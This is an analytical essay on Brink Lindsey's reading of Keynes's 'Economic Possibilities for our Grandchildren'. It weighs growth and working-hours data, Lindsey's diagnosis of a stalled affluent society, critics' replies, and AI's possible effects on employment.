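# Brink Lindsey's reading of Keynes's "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren"

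## Keynes's 1930 forecast and how Lindsey reads it

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) forecast that within a hundred years the richer countries would more or less overcome material want, and that their people would then have trouble knowing what to do with themselves. The essay appeared in two parts in the British weekly *The Nation & Athenaeum* in October 1930, early in the Great Depression. Keynes called the struggle for food, shelter and other necessities the "economic problem". Once people have won that struggle, they still face what he called the "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom to live well.

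Brink Lindsey is a senior vice president at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and was previously vice president for research at the libertarian Cato Institute. His 2007 book about life after scarcity, *The Age of Abundance*, was mostly cheerful. He returned to the subject in the more pessimistic *The Permanent Problem* (2026), where he argues that rich societies have dealt with the economic problem but are stuck on the permanent one.

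### Keynes's argument

Keynes starts from compound growth. For some four thousand years up to 1700, he reckoned, living standards in the civilised centres of the world went up and down without any great lasting rise, because people made few important inventions and failed to accumulate capital. Then both began to grow year on year, and steady growth over long periods gives startling totals. His illustration is the treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth put about £40,000 of her share into the Levant Company, and £40,000 growing at 3¼ per cent a year comes to roughly the £4 billion that Britain had invested abroad by 1930. (Very roughly: 350 years at that rate gives about £2.9 billion.)

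Keynes supposed that the world's capital might grow by 2 per cent a year, and thought it safe to say that technical efficiency in Europe was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, capital would be about 7.2 times as large after a century (1.02^100), though Keynes wrote seven and a half. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high a hundred years later, which requires growth of about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

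Keynes does not show how he got from his two growth rates to the range, but the rates do give a result within it. If 1 per cent more capital yields about a third of a per cent more output, a common assumption in modern growth accounting, the two rates together give output growth of about 1.7 per cent a year for a stable population, or just over a fivefold rise over the century. Lee Ohanian (2008), in *Back to the Future with Keynes*, finds the framework behind the essay remarkably close to modern growth models, in which technological progress drives a steady rise in income.

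Keynes concludes that, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population, humanity may solve the economic problem within a century, or at least have the solution in sight. He admits that human needs can seem insatiable, but distinguishes two kinds. We feel absolute needs whatever other people have, and relative needs only because satisfying them lifts us above our fellows. Relative needs may have no limit, since they rise with the general level. Absolute needs do have a limit, which we reach when we prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic ends. This test depends on how people choose to use their time as well as on whether they have enough to eat.

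Keynes presents the fifteen-hour week as a kind of therapy. He thinks the "old Adam" in us is so strong that for ages to come everybody will need some work to be contented. People will therefore share out whatever work remains, and three hours a day should be enough for most of them.

Keynes expected morals to change too. Once accumulating wealth no longer mattered much to society, people could see the love of money as a possession for what it is, "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". They could also drop the customs and rewards they tolerate only because these help capital grow. He also criticizes what he calls purposiveness, which means caring more about the remote results of one's actions than about their quality or immediate effects. In his example, the purposive man does not love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and really only the kittens' kittens. But Keynes says these changes must wait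 at least another hundred years. Until then, avarice and usury must remain our gods, because nothing else will get us out of economic necessity.

Keynes worried about the transition to abundance. He thought evolution had shaped people for the struggle for subsistence, and that success would take away their traditional purpose within a few decades. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", and thought he could already see it in the wives of the well-to-do, whom wealth had deprived of their usual tasks and who had found nothing better to do. He called the rich an advance guard, spying out the promised land for everyone else, and believed most of them had failed disastrously.

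### What happened to incomes and hours

Keynes's conditions did not hold. The Second World War began nine years after the essay, and world population has roughly quadrupled since 1930. Incomes still grew as fast as he had forecast. Twenty-Cent Paradigms (2014), an economics blog, calculates from the Maddison historical data that British output per head rose 4.37 times between 1930 and 2010, or 1.84 per cent a year, so Britain passed the bottom of Keynes's range twenty years early. Benjamin Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) found that output per head in the United States was on course for the full eightfold rise by 2029.

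Working hours did not fall as far as Keynes forecast. By Friedman's figures, Americans in full-time work worked about 69 hours a week in 1830 and 47 in 1930. The week kept shrinking after Keynes wrote, to just under 39 hours in 1970, but then levelled off. It was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012. Econlib's *AI Technology and Work* gives official figures for 2024, on a somewhat different basis, of 42 hours for full-time workers and 34.2 for all workers.

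Friedman describes the fifteen-hour forecast as roughly consistent with the previous hundred years, which seems generous. Weekly hours fell from 69 to 47 over that century, or about 0.4 per cent a year. Falling from 47 to 15 in the next century would take about 1.1 per cent a year, nearly three times as fast. Keynes's forecast therefore required a sharp acceleration, which did not happen. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours in the United States and other countries have fallen by a little under half a per cent a year over the long run, which halves them in about 150 years. At that rate, a 47-hour week in 1930 would shrink to about thirty hours by 2030.

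The working week is a narrow measure, though. The economist Alex Tabarrok measures work over a whole life in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026). Americans worked nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 now, a fall of some 40 per cent. Work also fell from about 30 per cent of a person's entire life, including sleep, to about 10 per cent. The shorter working year alone would have cut the share only to 18 per cent. The rest of the drop comes from longer childhoods, retirements and lives. Tabarrok told Fortune that a further fall to 5 per cent over the next fifty years "would be great" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*).

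Tabarrok's comparison begins sixty years before the essay, so it includes a considerable fall in working hours that Keynes already knew about. British figures from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts are a fairer test because they begin in 1931. According to AIER, a free-market research institute, they show expected lifetime work falling from 37.3 per cent of waking time in 1931 to 20.3 per cent in 2011. That is a fall of a little under half, compared with the two-thirds that a fifteen-hour week implies. Keynes was still wrong on this measure, but by much less, and a lot of the leisure he expected did come, mostly before and after people's working years.

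### Why people kept working

At least on average, people could have worked the shorter week and still earned more. ArtsJournal's *Keynes's Grandchildren* (2023) calculates that if hourly productivity rises sixfold, workers can cut their hours by two-thirds and still double their earned income. People instead chose, or had to accept, more goods and less free time than the shorter week would have given them.

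A rise in wages has two opposing effects on working hours. People can afford more time off, which economists call the income effect, but each hour off costs them more in lost pay, which is the substitution effect. Hours fall only to the extent that the income effect is stronger. Ohanian argues that Keynes got this balance wrong by assuming that as people grow richer, their leisure rises much faster, in percentage terms, than their consumption. Boppart and Krusell can account for the long-run record with stable preferences in which the income effect is only slightly stronger.

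Econlib reports that the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo suggest Keynes was misled by the example of the British gentlemen around him. A man who lives on inherited wealth can get richer without being able to earn more per hour, so he experiences the income effect and hardly any of the substitution effect. The suggestion fits the essay well, since Keynes's evidence about leisure comes from people with independent incomes.

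Friedman's main explanation is inequality. The median American family's income grew much more slowly than average output per head. It rose by 2.8 per cent a year in real terms from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then to 2012, and the slowdown began when the working week stopped shrinking. At the growth rate for the whole period, median income would reach about three and a half times its starting level in a century, while output per head would reach eight times. If pay moves in proportion to hours, a fifteen-hour week would leave the average American with about three times the income of 1930 but the median family only about a third better off, and few people would choose to work so little for so small a gain.

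This explains well why the American week stopped shrinking in the 1970s, but it explains less well why Keynes's forecast was wrong. On a steady path to fifteen hours, the week should have fallen to about thirty hours by 1970. It was 39, even though median incomes had grown faster over the previous quarter-century than Keynes's forecast required. Ordinary families shared in the prosperity of those years and still took most of it as income rather than shorter hours. The shortfall is not only American. Hours have fallen much further in Europe, as Twenty-Cent Paradigms notes, but western Europe is still nowhere near a fifteen-hour week.

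In *What Keynes' Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong*, Kaushik Basu (2024) blames long working hours on the appetite for consumption and the wish to keep up one's relative standing, citing Joseph Stiglitz on people who work harder to put a screen in every room. Keynes had seen that relative needs might be insatiable, but he didn't expect them to keep most people at work. In *Speculations on an arc of history*, Lindsey (2024) adds a cause that has little to do with appetite. He argues that people might have bought considerably more leisure if their societies had not made it so much more expensive to be a functioning member, with housing the worst case. If he is right, some of the long hours reflect prices that policy could change, and people's taste for leisure may be stronger than their working hours suggest.

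### What Lindsey keeps and what he rejects

Lindsey (2022), in *What is the permanent problem?*, calls his borrowing from Keynes "highly selective". He credits Keynes with two big insights, that capitalism would produce widespread plenty if people let it carry on and that working out what to do next would be hard. He also keeps Keynes's two stages of history, in which the permanent problem follows the economic problem. Keynes predicted a "nervous breakdown", and Lindsey thinks it is happening now, in the political crisis of the rich democracies and the wider malaise around it. The first chapter of the book takes the phrase as its title.

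Rich countries have reached mass plenty, a condition in which absolute poverty is the exception. In the Niskanen podcast *From material abundance to mass flourishing, with Brink Lindsey* (Kabaservice and Lindsey, 2026), Lindsey dates its arrival in America to the 1950s. Incomes then were far below four times their 1930 level, so his threshold is much lower than the one Keynes had in mind. Rich countries have not reached mass flourishing, by which Lindsey means that people develop and exercise their capacities while having close ties to others. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Assessing Brink Lindsey's "the Permanent Problem"*, summarises the ingredients of flourishing as close relationships, meaningful projects and rich experiences. Lindsey sees a "no-man's-land" between the two stages and groups its troubles into crises of inclusion, dynamism and politics.

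Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute objects to Lindsey's stages, arguing in a review carried by interest.co.nz that people have always pursued subsistence and flourishing together. He is surely right about individuals, since medieval peasants had friends and festivals. But Lindsey's claim is about what most people treat as pressing. He cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose World Values Surveys record a shift from survival values to self-expression values as deep poverty recedes. A shift in emphasis is enough for Lindsey's argument, though it implies a less distinct boundary than the word "stage" suggests.

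Lindsey thinks Keynes was simply wrong to forecast a fifteen-hour week, though he joked on the Human Progress podcast that, after subtracting the time people spend distracted by the internet, the real figure may be closer to fifteen than they would like to admit. He objects more strongly to Keynes's ideal. Keynes looks forward to honouring people who take no thought for the morrow, like the biblical lilies of the field. Lindsey finds a utopia without ambition, teamwork or great projects "profoundly unappealing", and notes that it has no apparent place for family life. He told Kabaservice that it was an Oxbridge don's idea of the good life. He wants a society that keeps extending its knowledge and mastery over nature, in which people who take no part in that work can find structure and meaning in other things.

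Lindsey is a little hard on Keynes here. Keynes says that life will be tolerable only for those who "have to do with the singing", so he is asking people to be active. He also says that it will remain reasonable to pursue economic aims for others after it has stopped being reasonable to pursue them for oneself. But the two do disagree about growth. Keynes wanted economics to become a matter for specialists, like dentistry. Lindsey writes in the book, in a passage he quotes in *Links and some thoughts about early critics*, that we are "not yet rich enough to enable and sustain widespread human flourishing". The economist Michael Rushton, in *Reading Brink Lindsey's The Permanent Problem* (2026), takes him to mean that nobody ever finally solves the economic problem, partly because people naturally want to make new things and partly because sharing is easier when there is more to share.

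### Whether it is still Keynes's problem

Keynes foresaw a problem that would begin once people no longer had to work, but Lindsey applies the diagnosis to people who mostly still have full-time jobs. Some readers overlook this difference. Adrian Wooldridge's column in Jewish World Review, for example, presents Lindsey's subject as how people can use their increased leisure well. Lindsey told Human Progress that Americans have plenty only because they work forty-hour weeks, which take up most of their waking hours for most of their adult lives. He added that many of them are one stroke of bad luck away from losing their job or car.

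On that description, there is a strong case that Lindsey is writing about a different problem from Keynes's. Keynes defined the permanent problem as how to use freedom from pressing economic cares and how to fill the leisure that growth would bring. Someone who works forty hours a week to pay the rent, and worries about the car, has neither the freedom nor the leisure. Keynes's test for getting past the economic problem was whether people prefer to turn their energies to non-economic purposes, and it isn't clear that such a person meets it. In his account of flourishing, Lindsey lists leisure among the resources people need to develop their capacities, so having too little of it is part of what holds them back, whereas Keynes feared they would have too much.

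Keynes expected the distress to appear first among the rich, who had nothing they needed to do. But Lindsey thinks the best-educated 20 to 30 per cent are doing well, largely because their jobs are interesting, and finds the distress among everybody else.

The case for continuity rests on Keynes's fear that people would lose a purpose as well as gain spare time, since they can lose the purpose even if they work the same hours. A miner in 1930 worked to keep a family fed and knew that the country needed coal. Lindsey describes people today who work about as long, at jobs that neither they nor anyone else considers important, for a standard of living they take for granted. Keynes also thought the change would be hardest on the ordinary person who "no longer has roots in the soil or in custom". Lindsey describes in much the same way families and neighbours who no longer need one another for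 practical reasons, as they once did.

Some of the leisure is real. Retirement has grown, and the share of men without degrees in the labour force has dropped a good deal since the mid-1960s, which puts some people in roughly the position Keynes described. Treating long hours as a symptom too, on the grounds that Keynes said we have been trained "to strive and not to enjoy", proves too much, because both short and long hours would then count in his favour.

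Lindsey is justified in taking from Keynes the question of how to live well once survival is no longer the main worry, because it applies to people with jobs as much as to people without them. But his diagnosis differs from Keynes's. Keynes predicted a breakdown from idleness, which would appear first among the rich and reach ordinary people as they gained leisure. Lindsey reports a breakdown that comes largely from dull or insecure work and weakening social ties, and that has reached ordinary people while they still have jobs. Because Keynes expected a different main cause, his forecast is weak support for the claim that the breakdown is happening, so Lindsey has to establish that claim with evidence about the present.

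## Why Lindsey thinks rich societies have stalled

In an essay for the Niskanen Center, Lindsey lists hunger, physical drudgery, ignorance and early death as deficits that economic growth has largely erased, as far as it can. Ending them gave people freedom as well as comfort, since a family that no longer needs its children in the fields can send them to school. In Human Progress' *Brink Lindsey discontent in the age of plenty*, he says once growth has filled such deficits, it mostly adds "bells and whistles" to a vehicle that each person still has to build. He makes an exception for longevity, because he thinks lives are still far too short.

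Lindsey thinks extra comforts can do damage as well as add less and less, because flourishing takes effort and easy pleasures compete for the same hours. *Productivity growth* (Lindsey 2024) describes how people end up buying things they wish they didn't want. In 1881 James Bonsack patented a machine that made over 70,000 cigarettes in a ten-hour day, when the best hand-rollers made about 3,000. Americans went from smoking 54 cigarettes a head in 1900 to 4,345 in 1963, and deaths from lung cancer followed. All of this counted as productivity growth. He argues that gambling, junk food and probably social media work similarly, because a minority of heavy users bring in most of the revenue and companies profit by wearing down their self-control.

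The cigarette example also suggests that people can recover. American smoking has fallen to a little over 1,000 cigarettes per person a year. Most of the earlier rise came before or during the arrival of mass affluence in the 1950s, so cheap temptations existed before affluence did. Lindsey agrees that societies can learn to handle such temptations, but he thinks they haven't yet learned to handle the present supply.

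### The crisis of inclusion

Lindsey uses the term "crisis of inclusion" to mean that growth no longer brings most people closer to a good life. He blames a loss of status at work and weaker personal ties.

Industrialisation needed enormous amounts of physical labour and routine clerical work. The jobs were often awful, but everyone could see that the country depended on them, and a steel strike was a national security crisis. Rich countries have since automated much of that work or moved it abroad, and technological progress now depends mainly on trained specialists. Lindsey (2026), in *Responding to the crisis of liberalism, Jonathan Rauch*, calls today's class divide the mirror image of the industrial one, because the old conflict arose from progress depending on ordinary workers and the new one arises from the end of that dependence. Ordinary workers' jobs are now cleaner, safer and better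 paid, but matter less to everyone else. He adds that Americans with and without degrees now have diverging chances of marrying, owning a home and living a long life.

Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, replies that most factory jobs were always miserable and that the working man's status was very low. He notes that the group losing status is mainly white men, since few women or black Americans would want their mid-century position back. Lindsey's own essay on productivity supports the point about misery. In 1913 Henry Ford had to hire over 52,000 people to keep a workforce of 14,000, so the typical worker lasted about three months.

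Lindsey answers that industrial workers put up with bad jobs because their living standards were rising faster than any large group's ever had, and because they lived in close communities. His point about living standards is persuasive, but it weakens his larger argument. By Friedman's figures, the median American family's income grew far more slowly after 1973. If workers miss fast-rising pay, much of their discontent comes from slow growth in ordinary incomes, which is closer to Keynes's economic problem than to his permanent one.

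Lindsey thinks personal ties have weakened because they have lost their practical functions. Spouses used to be partners in production. Children worked on the farm and later looked after their parents, while neighbours provided insurance against hard times and almost the only entertainment. People now get most of these things from the market or the welfare state. Lindsey told Kabaservice that friends and relatives have become one consumption option among many expertly marketed alternatives. People can drift away from their friends without deciding to, because watching a screen is easier on any given evening.

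Marian Tupy, who interviewed Lindsey for Human Progress, blames wealth less than the welfare state, which he would begin by abolishing. Lindsey says no complex modern economy has ever done without a welfare state, so he treats it as part of capitalism.

Lindsey's claim that families weaken as they lose practical functions does not easily explain differences between classes. Educated professionals can afford to buy more childcare, meals and entertainment than anyone else, so their family ties should have weakened the most, but Lindsey's own evidence shows that they have held up best. He suggests that the prospect of a good career teaches educated people self-denial and long-term planning, which carry over into private life. That may be right, but it would mean that losing practical functions is not enough to break families up.

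### The crisis of dynamism

Lindsey uses the term "crisis of dynamism" for the slowdown in growth and technological progress, above all in the physical world. He measures it by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. This growth has been slow for most of the past half-century, and he thinks rapid progress in computing hid how little was changing in housing, energy and transport.

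Some of the slowdown was unavoidable. DeLong lists one-time boosts to growth in Lindsey's account, such as women's entry into paid work and the spread of mass education. Lindsey also accepts that progress gets harder once people have made the easy discoveries. But in *Loss aversion (by any other name) and the decline of dynamism*, Lindsey (2022) sees a turning point in the early 1970s, and he thinks rich societies brought much of the slowdown on themselves.

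Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. As a society gets richer, more of its people have something to lose, such as a house with a view or a secure position in an industry. Lindsey combines this with the economist Mancur Olson's argument about people with a stake in the status quo. Cheaper communication helps these people organise, and they use planning rules, lawsuits and reviews to block whatever threatens them. Each blocked project may be a small loss to everyone else, but the losses add up.

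The evidence for loss aversion is weaker than Lindsey's use of it implies. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins discusses a review by David Gal and Derek Rucker, who conclude that current evidence does not show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains. It also isn't obvious that wealth makes people more cautious, since a rich household can absorb a loss that would ruin a poor one. Olson's argument doesn't depend on loss aversion, though. It requires only that people who expect to lose from a change can organise more easily than those who would gain.

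Lindsey adds a cultural cause, which he calls the "anti-Promethean backlash", after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humanity. *The anti-Promethean backlash* (Lindsey, 2023) defines it as a broad turn away from technologies that extend human mastery over nature. He distinguishes it from environmentalism, which he considers necessary and overdue. He says Americans could have responded to pollution by demanding cleaner machines, but instead they gave up going to the moon, stopped building nuclear plants and abandoned supersonic flight. He thinks concern for nature grows as countries get richer, and that in this case it arrived just after two world wars, the Holocaust and the atomic bomb had discredited the old faith in technology. Principled opponents of big projects then ended up on the same side as people protecting their own interests.

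Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute asked Postrel, a journalist who writes about technology and culture, why the backlash came around 1970 when earlier bursts of progress had made people want more. In a podcast with Lindsey (2026), *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, she answers that the United States sharply restricted immigration in 1924, and that three generations then grew up with few immigrants of their own age and took prosperity for granted. Lindsey objects that fifty years of renewed mass immigration have not undone the backlash, and he returns to the wars.

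France does not fit either explanation well. It suffered far more from the wars than the United States did and was also becoming rich, yet it began its largest nuclear construction programme in 1974. Affluence and bad memories may make a backlash more likely, but governments evidently still had a choice.

### The crisis of politics

Better policy could ease many of these troubles, but Lindsey thinks democracies are failing to provide it, which he calls a crisis of politics. He told Kabaservice that ordinary Americans once took part in politics through unions, farmers' associations and other mass organisations. Local branches trained leaders, some of whom rose to national office. From the 1960s, single-issue groups staffed by professionals replaced them, and members now do little more than write a cheque.

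Politics used to set an elite against people who had much less. Now, Lindsey argues, a business elite competes with a professional and managerial one, and ordinary people have little say in either camp. DeLong connects this with what the economist Thomas Piketty calls the "Brahmin left" of the highly educated and the "merchant right" of the wealthy. The two sides fight over culture and status, while workers' material interests get less attention. Many of those left out turn to candidates who frighten both elites. Lindsey thinks television and social media make this worse by rewarding emotion and spectacle over argument.

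Rauch agrees that the crisis of legitimacy is real and worldwide, but he traces more of it to particular mistakes. His American examples are the primary system, the McCain-Feingold campaign finance law and the failure to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Mistakes specific to one country cannot easily explain similar revolts in many, which favours Lindsey. But he also says the crisis has reached some less advanced countries, and mass affluence cannot explain it there.

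### Whether the indicators show a breakdown

Lindsey supports his diagnosis with a long list of social trends. Three of the most important are birth rates, reading and time spent with other people. All three have fallen in the United States, but it is much harder to show that affluence is responsible.

Lindsey's most serious warning is about the birth rate. He calls the collapse in fertility an "existential challenge" to the liberal way of life. The American total fertility rate was just under 1.6 children per woman in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Statistics, well below the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. But the rate peaked at about 3.8 in 1957, just as mass plenty arrived. It fell to about 1.7 in 1976, recovered to 2.1 by 2007 and then fell again, while Americans grew richer over the period as a whole. India is much poorer than the United States was in the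 1950s, and its rate has already dropped to about two. Rising incomes may contribute to low fertility, but mass plenty is clearly not necessary for it.

Reading scores have fallen by less. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with a 500-point scale, students in their last year of school averaged ten points lower in 2024 than in 1992. Three of those points were lost after 2019, a period that includes the pandemic. Lindsey's claim about falling IQ scores also has some support. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that scores on Norwegian conscription tests rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell, and that the same pattern appeared among brothers. This fits Lindsey's view that the cause is environmental, since a population's genes don't change so quickly, but it doesn't show whether the cause is screens, schools or something else.

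The best long-running data on loneliness measure time spent alone, which is not quite the same thing. Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie, using the American Time Use Survey, found that time alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019, and then to 333 in the first year of the pandemic. The increase of 24 minutes over the sixteen years before the pandemic is real but modest.

Tupy also raised a figure that is awkward for Lindsey. In Gallup surveys from 1979 to 2025, roughly 80 per cent of Americans said they were satisfied with their lives, although only about 20 per cent think the country is heading in the right direction. Lindsey gives little weight to the 80 per cent because he thinks psychologically healthy people make the best of whatever they have. He prefers to judge by conditions such as interesting work and stable families. This is reasonable, but he cannot then rely heavily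 on surveys that show pessimism, as he does when he describes the general mood.

### Strain, Rauch and the charge of exaggeration

The book's claim that "society is falling apart" annoyed two reviewers. Strain (2026), in *Is Affluence a Barrier to Living Well?*, cites two trends against it: American deaths from heart disease fell by 66 per cent between 1970 and 2022, and violent crime has halved in three decades. He also points out that the United States was much poorer in the 1850s and on its way to civil war. Strain thinks that people have material abundance and also struggle to live well, but that abundance is not the cause, because every society has struggled to live well.

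Rauch makes a similar complaint, drawing on his own memories. In *Let's Not Grant the Postliberal Critique of Market Liberalism*, his review in The UnPopulist, he compares Lindsey with the sociologist Philip Slater, whose 1970 bestseller *The Pursuit of Loneliness* also asked why such a prosperous country was so unhappy. Rauch found Slater's book brilliant at sixteen. Then inflation fell, the Soviet Union collapsed and the mood lifted, which convinced him that bad policy and bad leadership had caused the trouble. He writes that the first seven chapters of Lindsey's *The Permanent Problem* would pass for a "postliberal screed", a reference to the mostly right-wing thinkers who consider liberal modernity a mistake from the start.

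Lindsey replied to both in February 2026, mainly to reject that label. He agrees with post-liberals about some symptoms but sees them as side effects of liberalism's triumph over mass poverty. He quotes his own book, which says that people are better off than ever before, but that the past is too easy a standard for a society built around progress. He describes a split among liberals between "brokenists" like himself, who think populism is a misguided response to serious problems, and "anti-brokenists", who think every age has plenty of problems and that people have become less able to live with them.

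DeLong rightly calls the reviewers' reading of Lindsey "almost exactly wrong", since Lindsey wants to use capitalism's wealth to rebuild families, communities and associations. But DeLong defers his own verdict on Lindsey's diagnosis, so his defence establishes only what Lindsey believes.

Strain's objection about cause still stands. Lindsey told Rauch in August that "my bad guy is mass affluence", then added that affluence was also the greatest thing that ever happened. So Strain was right that the argument depends on affluence causing the trouble, and the February reply offers no new evidence that it does. Appealing to a higher standard doesn't justify the sentence about society falling apart either, because falling apart means getting worse than before.

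Lindsey has a better answer to the comparison with Slater. He thinks the troubles have been building since the 1950s, so Slater would have been describing an early stage of them. Lindsey's own change of mind shows how hard this is to test. In 2007 he believed the worst of the turmoil was over, but he now says the problems were growing the whole time.

### Whether meaning is capitalism's job

Lindsey told Postrel that when he complains about modern life, people answer that if incomes are rising, the rest is "not capitalism's job". Rauch makes this argument more carefully. He says that markets, science and elected politicians were never supposed to make people feel fulfilled, and that liberals since John Locke have said people must get their values elsewhere. For those values, he looks to families, communities and above all churches. He thinks American churches damaged themselves by becoming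 political and by asking too little of their members.

Lindsey accepts that liberalism never promised to supply meaning, but he argues that the growth of markets and bureaucracies weakened the institutions that did. Law and medicine used to hold themselves apart from commerce, universities valued learning for its own sake, and churches offered an alternative to making money. He thinks all of them have become more commercial or lost influence. Even if liberals are not to blame, he thinks the problem is still theirs to deal with.

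This is a good answer to the claim that markets are not responsible for meaning, because they can be at fault for damaging its sources even if they were never responsible for supplying it. But Lindsey still has to show that markets did the damage, and the history of American churches is mixed evidence. By Rauch's figures, about 70 per cent of Americans belonged to a church throughout twentieth-century polling, and fewer than half do now. Membership therefore held up through some forty years of mass affluence before it fell. Affluence might act with a long delay, but the timing is also consistent with Rauch's explanation.

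### Postrel on ambition

Status at work matters less if people can earn respect elsewhere. Lindsey suggested to Postrel that people now have fewer places to earn it. In a country of small towns, many people could stand out locally. A national economy lets more people compete, but in fewer contests.

Postrel doubts this, because she sees growing towns with many outlets for ambition in South Carolina, where her family still lives, and finds the same in Los Angeles. She thinks people who attended elite universities and live among their graduates get a distorted view. She concedes that opportunities have narrowed at the very top. Princeton admitted thirteen students from South Carolina when she applied in 1978 and only nine when she last checked, although the state had grown enormously and its schools had improved. She also disputes that today's ordinary jobs lack importance. Many people who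 would once have worked in factories now work in healthcare, in jobs such as X-ray technician that nobody considers unimportant.

Lindsey agreed about healthcare, and agreed "completely" that there are still many niches for ambition. He mentioned the spread of subcultures himself. He still maintains that Americans have less sense of limitless possibility than they did in the 1830s and 1840s, when (slavery aside) a labourer could save up and acquire land. This is a much smaller claim than his original one. If people can still win respect in a church, a running club or a hospital, the decline of factory work has taken away one important source of status, and Lindsey has not shown that they have nothing to replace it with.

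## What AI would change

Postrel's defence of modern work depends on there being other useful jobs for ordinary people when their old ones disappear. Lindsey doubts that there always will be. In *What are humans for?*, written in 2023 after the first rapid gains in generative AI, he takes seriously the prospect that AI could make a large part of the population unemployable.

### Work that no longer pays

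Economists usually answer fears about automation by pointing to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work. They argue that people always want more things, so there is always something useful left to do. Lindsey accepts this but points out that the remaining work could be worth so little that nobody gains by doing it. That happened to horses. They could still pull carts after cars, trucks and tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and upkeep. The number of horses and mules in America fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

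For people, Lindsey replaces the cost of feed with the "social minimum", the standard of living a society guarantees whether or not someone works. Rich countries raise it as they get richer. Once a person's work is worth less than the minimum, taking a job no longer makes economic sense.

In an invented example, a worker produces and is paid $30,000 a year in a country that guarantees everyone an income of at least $20,000. Having a job leaves the worker $10,000 better off. AI then makes the same services cheaper, so the worker's output and wage fall to $26,000, while the country grows richer and raises its guarantee to $28,000. Employers still offer the job, but the worker would now lose $2,000 a year by taking it. Either change alone would have left the worker better off with the job, by $6,000 if only the wage had fallen and by $2,000 if only the guarantee had risen.

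The example assumes that people lose the guarantee when they take a job. Under a universal basic income, they would keep it, so any wage would leave them with more money, although they might not think the extra money was worth working forty hours a week.

Lindsey believes the process has already begun. Among American men aged 25 to 54, the share who had a job or were looking for one fell from 97 per cent in 1960 to 89 per cent when he wrote. Most of the decline was among less-skilled men. He thinks the decline amounts to technological unemployment, though people rarely call it that.

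More recent figures give him less support. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate was already down to about 88 per cent in the mid-2010s and was a little over 89 per cent in 2024. So the long decline stopped about a decade ago and did not resume in the first two years of generative AI. Over the same six decades, the rate for women of that age rose from about 43 to about 78 per cent. Custom, not low pay, had kept many of them out, but tens of millions of extra people did find paid work, including many without degrees.

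Machines are also only part of the reason men left work. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the U.S. Employment-to-Population Ratio*, review the evidence for the years after 1999 and find that the most important causes were foreign trade and industrial robots. Disability benefits mattered less. The American social minimum is too low to have drawn many men out of work. A healthy man of thirty-five without children can get some help with food and often with medical care, but no regular cash income from the federal government. If he stops working, he probably depends on a partner or his parents. His wage may well have become too low to be worth the trouble, but he is comparing it with the support his family will put up with giving him, which economic growth does not automatically raise.

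The economist David Autor (2024) expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs. He points out that everyone who will turn thirty in 2053 has already been born, and that birth rates have fallen sharply across the industrialised world. He also thinks AI could rebuild the middle class by raising the value of ordinary workers' expertise. Scarce labour would normally push wages up and keep them above Lindsey's threshold, but only for workers whom machines cannot replace.

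AI's effect on ordinary workers therefore depends on whether companies build it to assist them or to replace them. Jennifer Harris, a former economic official in the Biden administration, writes that AI could make workers more capable, "but so far it's doing the opposite" (quoted in Daniel, 2026, *We are witnessing the rise of a new aristocracy*). Her essay draws on work by Autor and two other MIT economists. Lindsey accepts that AI might help ordinary workers, and he calls his own view a bet that current trends will continue.

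### When professionals lose their position

In 2023 Lindsey expected most of the damage at the low end of the labour market, but he now also worries about people with degrees. In 1900 nearly 80 per cent of American workers were farmers, manual labourers or servants, and by the early twenty-first century about 60 per cent had office jobs, so he used to assume that growth would keep making "room at the top". Lindsey (2025), in *The rise and fall of cognitive fitness*, gives up that assumption. The extra pay that American workers get for a college degree doubled from about 40 to 80 per cent between 1980 and 2000, but it has since stagnated and slipped a little. He thinks the main reason is weaker demand for graduates, and with AI learning to do knowledge work he sees little chance of a recovery.

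In his February 2026 essay *Superhuman AI would bring the permanent problem front and center*, Lindsey writes that if AI automated white-collar work, the crisis of inclusion would reach professionals, as it has already reached blue-collar workers. He expects that this would worsen the political upheaval, because professionals are articulate and organised.

Lindsey told Postrel in August that he expects AI to "turbocharge people at the top", while many others hand their thinking over to it and become dependent on it. He also expects it to automate routine and middling office work and reduce demand for the bottom half of white-collar workers. He sees today's populism as a revolt by people without degrees, who have caused a great deal of commotion even though they are the hardest to organise. If many office workers come to feel the same way, he expects "lots of fireworks politically".

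Peter Turchin, who studies why states break down, gives a historical reason to take this seriously. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, he argues that popular discontent does not make a revolution until breakaway members of the elite organise it. Unemployed lawyers and analysts could do that. Professionals may also use their licensing boards, associations and lobbyists to keep AI out of their jobs, much as Lindsey says homeowners use planning rules to keep out new buildings. That would protect their position but worsen the crisis of dynamism Lindsey describes.

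Lindsey's two accounts of graduates are also in some tension. In 2025 he wrote that technology was no longer raising the demand for skill as fast as it once did. In 2026 he told Postrel that AI would intensify the old trend towards inequality. Both can be true if AI makes a few graduates much more productive and the rest easier to replace. But then the average gap between people with and without degrees could narrow even while those at the very top get further ahead, and the class divide he describes would no longer follow education so closely.

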